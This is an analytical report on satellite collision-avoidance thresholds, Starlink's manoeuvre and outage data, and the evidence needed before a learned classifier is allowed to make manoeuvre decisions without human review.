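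The decision itself is a fixed rule. SpaceX reports that its satellites manoeuvre when the probability of collision (Pc) exceeds 3e-7, or 3 in 10 million, and that they also apply miss-distance criteria, which it does not specify. Ravi and colleagues also describe the decision as a Pc threshold, and neither SpaceX nor Hejduk, Miller and colleagues mention a learned model in the decision.

### From 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 10 million

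SpaceX has lowered its threshold. Space Intel Report put it at 1e-5 in an early reporting period, when a much smaller fleet made 2,219 manoeuvres in six months. ISS Tracker's *Improved thresholds and SSA accuracy can reduce most satellite collision risk* put it at around 1e-6. A threshold of 3e-7 is more than 300 times stricter than the usual 1e-4.

| Six months ending | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
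| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The first two totals come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), and the third from *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

The number of Starlink collision-avoidance manoeuvres nearly tripled in the six months to May 2025, but SpaceX lowered the threshold for manoeuvring during the same period. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* notes that this change makes it hard to draw conclusions about the orbital environment.

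The later rise of 39% also has several possible causes. The fleet grew, and SpaceX began moving about 4,400 satellites from an altitude of 550 kilometres to 480, according to SlashGear's *Starlink Lowers Over 4,000 Satellites Following Near-Miss With China*. The move changes which objects those satellites encounter. The rate per satellite is more useful for comparison, and it now averages about 36 manoeuvres a year for first-generation satellites and about 46 for second-generation ones.

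### What a very low threshold changes

Starlink's threshold of 3e-7 still leaves borderline events, but mistakes about them are much less serious. A Starlink satellite moves at a Pc of 1e-4, where the six analysts in the 2025 survey often disagreed. Its borderline events are at 2e-7 or 4e-7, where a wrong no-go leaves about one three-hundredth as much risk as it would at 1e-4.

The low threshold also reduces the problem of dilution. The table uses the simplified formula from earlier, with a hard-body radius of 10 metres. The last two columns give the share of direct hits for which the computed Pc would be too low to trigger a manoeuvre.

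| Position uncertainty σ | Moves if predicted miss is under (1e-4) | Moves if predicted miss is under (3e-7) | Direct hits missed (1e-4) | Direct hits missed (3e-7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 280 m | 440 m | 2% | 0.006% |
| 200 m | 450 m | 820 m | 8% | 0.02% |
| 500 m | 590 m | 1,800 m | 50% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 m | never | 3,200 m | 100% | 0.6% |

At a σ of 500 metres, the lower threshold triggers a manoeuvre for nearly every direct hit that the usual one would miss, but it also triggers manoeuvres for passes up to three times as far away. If passes are spread evenly over the encounter plane, the number of manoeuvres grows with the square of that distance, so the satellite manoeuvres about nine times as often.

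Nearly all of these manoeuvres are unnecessary. If Pc is accurate, a satellite that manoeuvres at the threshold of 3e-7 will move about 3.3 million times for each collision it avoids. If all 207,152 manoeuvres had been for events at that threshold, they would have prevented about 0.06 collisions in total. The true figure is probably higher, because many events must have had a larger Pc, but SpaceX does not publish the distribution.

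The risk left by a higher threshold matters more for a large fleet. Suppose each satellite has 40 conjunctions a year, each with a Pc of 1e-6. An operator who ignores them all can expect about one collision every 25,000 years with one satellite, but one every two and a half years with 10,000. Lewis and Skelton make the same point about large constellations, although operators have traditionally accepted the risk from such conjunctions.

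Starlink can tolerate frequent avoidance manoeuvres partly because its satellites already make small corrections, often daily, to hold their place in the constellation. Most NASA satellites need a specially planned interruption to manoeuvre, even at the usual threshold. Hejduk and Snow found that these satellites' conjunctions exceed that threshold fewer than eight times a year on average, so manoeuvring as often as a Starlink satellite would require at least four times as many interruptions.

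Good tracking also reduces the number of manoeuvres that a low threshold requires. In the table, reducing σ from 1,000 metres to 100 shrinks the distance that triggers a manoeuvre from 3,200 metres to 440, which would cut the number of manoeuvres about fifty-fold. The space-safety analyst Dan Oltrogge, quoted by ISS Tracker, recommends combining a stricter threshold with tracking ten times as accurate. He estimates that typical operators remove only about 7% of their collision risk with a threshold of 1e-4.

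Oltrogge considers Starlink's approach effective, given the lack of collisions. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the threshold contributed, because a fleet with a somewhat higher threshold might also have avoided every collision so far.

### When the warning comes too late

The FCC requires SpaceX to report each case in which a satellite fails to reduce the risk as intended. In the six months to May 2026, SpaceX recorded 22 of these "outages", or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres:

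| Cause | Outages |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites that nobody had yet screened or tracked well enough | 5 |
| A manoeuvring satellite whose operator gave a poor forecast or none | 2 |
| An interruption at Space-Track.org, the website that delivers the CDMs | 3 |

Five of the 12 tracking failures involved one object, RBSP A, which radars track poorly because of its stretched orbit and long booms.

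These figures don't give a rate of missed conjunctions. SpaceX publishes neither the Pc nor the miss distance for the 22 events, and its count excludes objects too small to track. For the 207,152 manoeuvres, it doesn't report how close each satellite would have come to the other object if it had stayed on course. Nobody can therefore use the filing to calculate the rule's recall or precision, or to compare the rule with a learned classifier on the same events.

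All 22 outages came from late, missing or inconsistent data, and a learned classifier receiving the same messages would face the same problem. It might learn to distrust forecasts for an object such as RBSP A, but engineers could also write a rule for that. A classifier might also identify many of the needless manoeuvres, although SpaceX has less reason to want this than an operator for whom each manoeuvre is expensive.

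Active satellites can cause even later warnings, because they can change course at any time. On 1 October 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9 kilometres from another operator's satellite. About four and a half hours before closest approach, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, and the predicted miss distance fell to 57 metres. SpaceX detected the change in less than an hour, and the Starlink moved to pass 1 kilometre away, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*, which reports on a SpaceX post of 6 October 2026.

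SpaceX's *Stargaze*, a description of the company's tracking system, appears to discuss the same encounter. The system observes passing objects with the star trackers on Starlink satellites, which are cameras that normally help a satellite work out which way it is pointing. SpaceX says the system returns screening results within minutes, and argues that the escape might have failed if observations had been less frequent, screening slower or human approval necessary.

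The case for fast tracking is convincing, since the military's next screening might have come too late. The argument against human approval is weaker, because more than three hours remained after SpaceX detected the manoeuvre, and an analyst on call could have approved a prepared plan in minutes. Approval would have been a serious obstacle only if nobody had been available, or if many such cases had arrived at once.

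In August 2026, another Starlink had only 30 minutes' warning after a similar unannounced manoeuvre. It didn't have time to use its thrusters, so it turned edge-on to present the smallest possible target, and the two satellites passed 134 metres apart. Turning edge-on lowers the collision probability by reducing the effective hard-body radius, but it doesn't increase the distance between the satellites as a thruster manoeuvre would.

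Tesla Mag also reports that, over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of an unannounced manoeuvre. Most were probably harmless, but if any of the manoeuvres had created a danger, the Starlink satellite would have lacked the information to react. UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after Starlink close approaches* reports that Starlink satellites avoided about 650 active satellites from other operators in recent months, and that only about half of these belonged to operators that shared their planned paths. SpaceX estimates that Stargaze tracks about 90% of the manoeuvring satellites that cross Starlink's orbits.

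New launches create a similar gap. On 12 December 2025, a satellite launched on a Chinese Kinetica 1 rocket passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. Thubron reports in *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has* that SpaceX blamed a lack of coordination. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that the pass came nearly 48 hours after the rocket had released its satellites, when the launch mission was over. Chinese researchers cited by SlashGear said that orbit data for the satellite became available less than 14 minutes before the pass. The same launch caused three of the 22 outages in SpaceX's report, probably including this one.

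### When both satellites can move

A second active satellite also makes the decision harder when both operators have good data, because the two may move into each other's path.

In September 2019, ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of a Starlink satellite. SpaceX had decided several days earlier not to move, because the collision risk was only 1 in 50,000. The Space Review reports that when the risk rose to about 1 in 1,000, a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept its operator from seeing the updates, so the failure was in communication between people. Under today's rule, a Starlink would have moved at the 1 in 50,000 estimate, which is 67 times the current threshold.

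Automatic manoeuvres do not prevent this kind of confusion. In 2021, China moved its space station twice to avoid Starlinks. Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns* reports that the astronomer Jonathan McDowell observed that one of the Starlinks appeared to have moved as well. It was unclear whether SpaceX would have told China's space agency about such a manoeuvre.

Operators can agree in advance which satellite will move. SpaceX and NASA have agreed that Starlinks will make all the avoidance manoeuvres between their fleets. In return, NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them. For satellites that cross Starlink's orbits on their way elsewhere, SpaceX often splits the responsibility by time. The crossing satellite moves if there is plenty of time left, and the Starlink can still act nearer the time of closest approach if the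 risk remains. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlinks fewer than 20 times in six months.

According to Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, agreements like NASA's do not work between two fast automated constellations. Each may decide on a manoeuvre only a few hours before making it, too late for the other to learn of it through official screening. Even if only one constellation is responsible for avoiding collisions, the other may be about to make a routine correction in the same direction.

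NASA's Starling, a group of four small satellites that plan their own manoeuvres, flew close enough to Starlink to test a way for the two operators to coordinate avoidance manoeuvres. In the extended mission, Starling 1.5, both operators would submit their planned paths to a shared screening service, which would quickly report any conjunctions and let one side accept responsibility for moving. The test plan set the threshold for action far below the usual level so that the system could be tested on harmless conjunctions. People monitored the system and could switch it off, and they were to handle any serious conjunction manually.

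In the test, a Starling satellite accepted responsibility, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite, according to NASA. This shows that two operators' automated systems can coordinate, but NASA's account does not include the number of such manoeuvres or how often coordination failed. The extended mission is due to end in December 2026, according to ISS Tracker's *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms*.

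Fast screening is now spreading beyond the test. SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that SpaceX opened Stargaze to other operators on 25 August 2026. The US government's service, TraCSS, can return results within two to five minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*. Neither service can reveal a manoeuvre in advance if the operator keeps it secret.

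A fixed threshold also cannot account for everything that matters in such encounters. An essay in The Space Review, summarised in Mediasat's *Супутники Starlink за пів року здійснили понад 207 тис. маневрів ухилення* (2026), argues that full automation turns a Pc estimate into permission to change orbit. The right response to the same Pc may depend on how fresh the data are, whether the other object can move and how much time remains for coordination. For debris, this objection is weak at Starlink's threshold, because SpaceX loses so little by making an unnecessary manoeuvre. It is much stronger when the other object is active, since moving may then increase the danger.

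### CREAM and AUTOCA

ESA's main project in this area, Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation (CREAM), was still a ground-based prototype in August 2025. ESA's *CREAM* (2025) describes software that assesses conjunctions, designs avoidance manoeuvres for ground staff to carry out, and helps operators negotiate over who should move. If they cannot agree, the software could refer the case to a mediation service. ESA was about to expand its pilot tests and preparing demonstrations in orbit, some as software on other missions' satellites and one on a dedicated mission.

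AUTOCA (short for "autonomous collision avoidance") is an earlier prototype that, despite its name, leaves the go/no-go decision to people. The Spanish company GMV developed it with ESA and the satellite operator Eutelsat. *AUTOCA Autonomous Collision Avoidance System* (Stroe, Stanculescu and colleagues, 2021) presents the prototype.

AUTOCA uses a neural network to forecast how uncertain the other object's position will be. The software then calculates Pc for many possible future miss distances and weights each by how likely it is. This gives the chance that Pc will end above the threshold, like the 24% in the earlier forecasting example. The network supplies one input to a calculation that people can check, and the software applies fixed thresholds to the result.

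Stroe and colleagues started with about 151,000 events, but only around 40% of the messages contained a meaningful update on the other object, and these updates were typically 15 hours apart. Their best network had a typical error of about 14% when forecasting the uncertainty at three days before TCA, and about 30% for the uncertainty at TCA. The 30% applies to the variance, σ², so the error in σ is closer to 15%. With a predicted miss of 500 metres, forecasting a σ of 170 metres instead of 200 more than halves Pc, from 5.5e-5 to 2.3e-5. The researchers tested only these forecasts and give no error rates for go/no-go decisions.

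To give operators as much time as possible, AUTOCA looks for the latest manoeuvre that would work. It then counts back from that manoeuvre, allowing time to prepare and send the commands, check the new path for other conjunctions, and hold a meeting where the satellite's experts review the recommendation and make the final decision.

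## What evidence would justify letting a classifier act without review?

An operator who wants a learned classifier to decide alone, without AUTOCA's meeting of experts, needs evidence that the classifier's errors will be rare enough. NASA's guidance on automated manoeuvres gives no acceptable error rate, so the operator has to choose one. It is hard to prove that a classifier meets even a modest target, because dangerous events are so uncommon.

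### What official documents require

NASA publishes practices for constellations that plan their own manoeuvres. The software should send each plan to ground control early enough for a fresh screening. It should then carry out the plan as announced, even if a more efficient option appears, because other operators rely on it. If a manoeuvre fails, the operator should quickly submit a corrected path. Ground staff must be able to abort any planned manoeuvre, and to suspend automatic avoidance while another operator moves.

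These practices limit the harm from a wrong go, but they don't include a maximum miss rate for an automated no-go. The 1e-4 threshold is the probability of collision (Pc) at which operators should act, and it doesn't limit how often their software may fail to act.

According to NASA's *CARA Overview*, spacecraft that the agency owns, develops or operates must also follow *NPR 8079.1*, its procedural requirements for collision avoidance. CARA, NASA's conjunction assessment programme, must evaluate and approve the "relevance, utility, and validity" of outside tools before uncrewed missions use them. Each of these missions also agrees with CARA in writing how it will assess and respond to conjunctions. The chapters on responsibilities and early planning set no error rate for "validity", so they leave that judgement to CARA.

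CARA also reviews a mission's planned response to each conjunction that is serious enough to need one. This review would catch some bad manoeuvre plans, but probably not a wrong no-go, because it starts only after somebody has judged the event serious.

Neither the machine learning handbook from ECSS, the European space standards body, nor the proposed EU Space Act obliges an operator to keep a classifier's miss rate below a set figure, because the handbook is guidance and the Act is not yet law. The European aviation regulator, EASA, classifies machine learning systems by how much authority they have. Its 2024 guidance covered systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that act alone.

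No official benchmark exists even for screening, the simpler step of finding close approaches. The Office of Space Commerce's *Conjunction Screening Testset Users Guide* (2026) accompanies a set of predicted satellite paths and the close approaches that a validated tool found among them. The office can't guarantee that the list is complete, and it tells developers to use the set only to check their own work, not to validate software for operations. A benchmark for go/no-go decisions would be harder to build, because the right answer also depends on tracking data that don't exist yet.

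### How many dangerous events a test needs

Suppose a classifier has a true miss rate of m, and a test contains n independent dangerous events. The chance that it catches them all is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that m is below 1%, the test must be long enough that a classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

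The test therefore needs 299 dangerous events without a miss. The same reasoning gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score on n events leaves open:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The table applies this to the public archive that Uriot and colleagues describe.

| Dangerous events, all caught | Source | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ESA archive, last Pc of at least 1e-4 | 9.5% |
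| 131 | ESA archive, last Pc of at least 1e-5 | 2.3% |
| 299 | minimum for a 1% limit | 1.0% |
| 515 | ESA archive, last Pc of at least 1e-6 | 0.6% |

The 515 events in the last row are not sufficient, because only 30 of them reached the threshold that most operators use. For those 30, the limit is still 9.5%. ESA's archive covers about five years, so at the same rate, collecting 299 such events would take about 50 years.

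A single miss raises the requirement from 299 events to 473, and two misses raise it to 628. Even a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would get through the 299-event test without a miss only about 22% of the time. DLR's network would fail a test of any reasonable size, because it missed 7% of the 800 dangerous passes in its own simulation.

The formula also assumes that the events are independent. Many conjunctions involve debris from the same break-up, follow the same solar storm or depend on the same radar, so a classifier that misses one may well miss the others. NASA's simulated data, for example, contain 3,998 cases that Mashiku and colleagues generated from eight original encounters. If a classifier always got all of an encounter's variants right or all of them wrong, the set would count as only eight independent events, and a perfect score would still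 be consistent with a miss rate of up to 31%.

### What simulation can add

A simulation can supply as many dangerous events as a test needs, with a known outcome for each. If a classifier caught all of 3,000 simulated dangerous events, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.1%, but only for events like the simulated ones. Developers can also simulate conditions that are rare in the archives, such as a series of messages that stops early.

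In the simulation by Ravi and colleagues, the radar errors of about 15 metres are random and average zero, so the average over a session of 120 measurements is off by only about 1.4 metres (15/√120). A real radar with a constant error of 10 metres would still be off by 10 metres, however many measurements were averaged. If the orbit software doesn't account for that error, it will also report a covariance that is too small, and a classifier trained on the simulation was trained on no examples of this.

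Suppose 5% of real dangerous events involve something the simulation leaves out, such as a solar storm or an unannounced manoeuvre, and the classifier misses half of those events. That adds 2.5 percentage points to its miss rate, however many simulated events it classifies correctly.

Developers can look for gaps in a simulation by training a second model to tell simulated series of conjunction data messages (CDMs) from real ones. If that model succeeds easily, the simulation lacks something that real data contain. Developers can also test the classifier on a simulation that another team built with different assumptions. Neither check can reveal a type of event that is also missing from the real data.

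### From a miss rate to a risk budget

The 1% in the calculation above is only an example. An operator can work out a suitable limit from the number of collisions they are willing to risk.

A fleet with 1,000 events a year and an average Pc of 1e-4 can expect 0.1 collisions a year, or one every ten years, if Pc is accurate and no satellite ever moves. If a classifier catches 93% of the true collisions and the satellites avoid all of those, the expected number falls to 0.007 a year, or about one every 140 years. The 93% is the network's recall in DLR's simulation, so applying it to real collisions is an assumption.

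Manoeuvres don't remove all the risk either. If each one leaves 3% of the original risk, in line with the reduction NASA recommends, the total rises from 0.007 to about 0.01.

The network also gave a go for 18% of the safe events in its simulation, which for this fleet means about 180 manoeuvres a year. A fair comparison gives a plain Pc threshold the same 180 manoeuvres. The result depends on how Pc varies between events. In this invented example, a few events carry most of the risk:

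| Pc | Events a year | Expected collisions without manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| 5e-3 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 6e-4 | 50 | 0.030 |
| 1.25e-4 | 120 | 0.015 |
| 6.1e-6 | 820 | 0.005 |

A threshold of 1e-4 selects the 180 events in the top three rows. If those manoeuvres succeed, 0.005 expected collisions remain, compared with 0.007 for the classifier. The plain threshold is therefore slightly safer for the same number of manoeuvres.

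Now suppose that all 1,000 events have a Pc of exactly 1e-4. The threshold can't rank them, and 180 manoeuvres chosen at random would leave 0.082 expected collisions. A classifier that caught 93% of the collisions would be far better. But that 93% is also hardest to believe in this case, because the classifier would have to find differences between the events that Pc doesn't reflect.

If the collision probability (Pc) perfectly summarised the conjunction data messages, no other rule based on those messages could prevent more collisions than a Pc threshold with the same number of manoeuvres. A learned classifier can therefore beat the threshold only where Pc is flawed, for example because certain covariances are regularly too small. Its developers should have to show on real events that it does.

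The budget also determines how much evidence the operator needs. If the fleet above can accept 0.001 expected collisions a year from missed conjunctions, the classifier may miss 1% of the risk. In that case, 299 events without a miss are enough, provided that misses are no more common among the riskiest events. If the operator of a single satellite expects 0.002 collisions a year without manoeuvres and accepts 0.0002, the classifier may miss 10% of the risk, and 29 events without a miss are enough. ESA's 30 public events would just be enough if they resembled the satellite's own conjunctions.

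### Authority to add manoeuvres or to cancel them

Operators already let software dismiss most conjunctions, because their Pc is practically zero. A classifier matters only when it disagrees with the threshold:

| Pc | Classifier's decision | Change from the plain threshold | If the classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| below the threshold | go | adds a manoeuvre | false alarm |
| above the threshold | no-go | cancels a manoeuvre | missed conjunction |

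A classifier that can only add manoeuvres never cancels one that the threshold calls for. Its mistakes waste fuel and working time, but the operator can see them and cap the number of extra manoeuvres per month. Evidence about its false alarm rate is also easy to collect, because almost every event is safe. If it raises no false alarm in 3,000 safe events, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

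Such a classifier should start with debris, because an extra go near another active satellite could cause the collision it was meant to prevent.

However, adding manoeuvres has little benefit. In the invented fleet, events below the threshold account for only 0.005 expected collisions, so even perfectly chosen extra manoeuvres couldn't prevent more than that unless Pc was wrong.

Most operators would gain more from cancelling manoeuvres. Cancelling those for the 120 events at 1.25e-4 would save two-thirds of the fleet's manoeuvres but raise the remaining risk from 0.005 to 0.020. Raising the threshold to 5e-4 would have the same effect, so a classifier is useful here only if it cancels as many manoeuvres with less added risk.

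NASA suggests that operators who have more high-risk conjunctions than they can handle could relax the threshold tenfold for events where a collision would produce little debris, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces. A classifier should also have to outperform this simple rule.

Wrongly cancelled maneuvers are hard to notice. At a collision probability (Pc) of 1.25e-4, a satellite that stays on course will pass safely 7,999 times out of 8,000, so a bad classifier could look good for many years. Operators therefore need evidence from dangerous events before they let a classifier cancel maneuvers without review, but can largely do without it if the classifier can only add maneuvers.

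### A staged test

The sequence below is a synthesis of NASA's requirements and the weaknesses of published tests. No agency has issued it.

| Stage | Classifier's authority | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed terms | none | The operator has written down the truth label, the cut-off score and the risk budget |
| 2. Held-out events | none | Error rates stay within the limits on missions and solar conditions absent from training |
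| 3. Borderline events | none | Errors near the threshold and on diluted events, counted separately, also stay within the limits |
| 4. Calibration | none | The classifier's probabilities match the outcomes at the real base rate |
| 5. Silent running | none, analysts decide | The classifier does better than a plain threshold on the same live events |
| 6. Limited authority | adds manoeuvres for debris, then cancels some | Errors and manoeuvre counts stay within the limits |
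| 7. Routine use | agreed types of event | Monitoring continues, and a breach sends the classifier back to stage 5 |

The operator should set the evaluation criteria, including the truth label, before seeing any results, because the same no-go decision can count as right under one label and wrong under another.

For the second stage, outside researchers can do only part of the work with ESA's public archive. The archive identifies missions by number, according to Uriot and colleagues, so they can train on some missions and test on others. But ESA replaced the dates with the time left until closest approach, so they cannot train on earlier years and test on later ones. The archive also covers 2015 to 2019, when solar activity was falling towards its minimum. A classifier that does well on it may still fail when solar activity is high.

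The classifier should be tested on a separate sample of borderline events. A set of 300 dangerous events might include only 40 diluted ones, and even if the classifier catches all 40, its true miss rate on diluted events could be as high as 7.2%. An operator who can't collect more of them should keep sending diluted events to an analyst.

In silent running, the classifier receives live messages and records its decisions, but nobody acts on them. Mashiku and colleagues describe a similar validation run, alongside normal operations, as a later step for their neural networks. Such a run can expose problems that don't show up in archived data, such as late messages or a change in how the tracking network computes covariances. But it can't quickly prove a low miss rate. Ten satellites, each with 7.8 events a year above 1e-4 (the higher of the two rates that Hejduk and Snow found), would take almost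 four years to produce 299 such events.

Analysts' manoeuvres would normally spoil part of this record. The operator can avoid that by continuing to calculate the path the satellite would have taken without the manoeuvre and comparing it with new tracking of the debris.

Once the classifier has authority to act without review, the operator needs a rule for withdrawing that authority. Suppose the permitted miss rate is 1% and the operator withdraws authority after four misses in 100 dangerous events. A classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1% would trigger the rule by chance about 2% of the time. If its miss rate rose to 5%, it would trigger the rule about three times in four. The invented fleet has 180 events a year above the threshold, so it would need almost seven months to collect 100, and a small fleet might need many years.

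Operators should therefore also watch the inputs, which can change within days. Old tracking data or a solar index outside the range of the training data is a reason to return decisions to analysts before any misses occur. NASA usually considers data unfit to act on if the forecast covers a longer period than the tracking it is based on. Operators should treat a retrained classifier as new and at least repeat the tests on held-out events.

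### Explanations or measured reliability

Mashiku and colleagues argue that reliable scores aren't enough. They think conjunction decisions need a clear justification because the stakes are high and someone is accountable, but neural networks give little insight into the physical reasons for their output.

Measured reliability is arguably sufficient evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. Human explanations also don't guarantee good decisions. The six analysts in the 2025 survey all gave reasons, yet they disagreed widely.

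That reply would be convincing if operators could measure reliability well, but they may have only 30 dangerous events to test a classifier on, whereas aspirin had millions of patients. With so little data, it helps to examine how the model makes its decisions. When Ravi and colleagues tested which inputs their network used, they found that it hardly relied on Pc. This pointed to a weakness that its 93% recall didn't reveal, which was that the training label didn't account for the objects' size. An operator should require this kind of inspection before giving a classifier any authority.

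An explanation for each decision is less useful if the classifier acts without review, because nobody reads it in time to change the decision. It may help investigators after an accident, but they could learn more from a stored copy of the model and its inputs, which would let them rerun the decision and see what would have changed it. Explanations can also mislead, since "small radial separation" sounds equally sensible whether the orbit data are right or wrong.

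A design like AUTOCA's avoids part of the dispute because its network only forecasts the uncertainty in the debris's position. Staff can check that forecast against later messages whenever a radar has observed the debris again, even if the event was harmless, so they can learn from thousands of events instead of 30. However, an accurate forecast of the uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct decision near the threshold.
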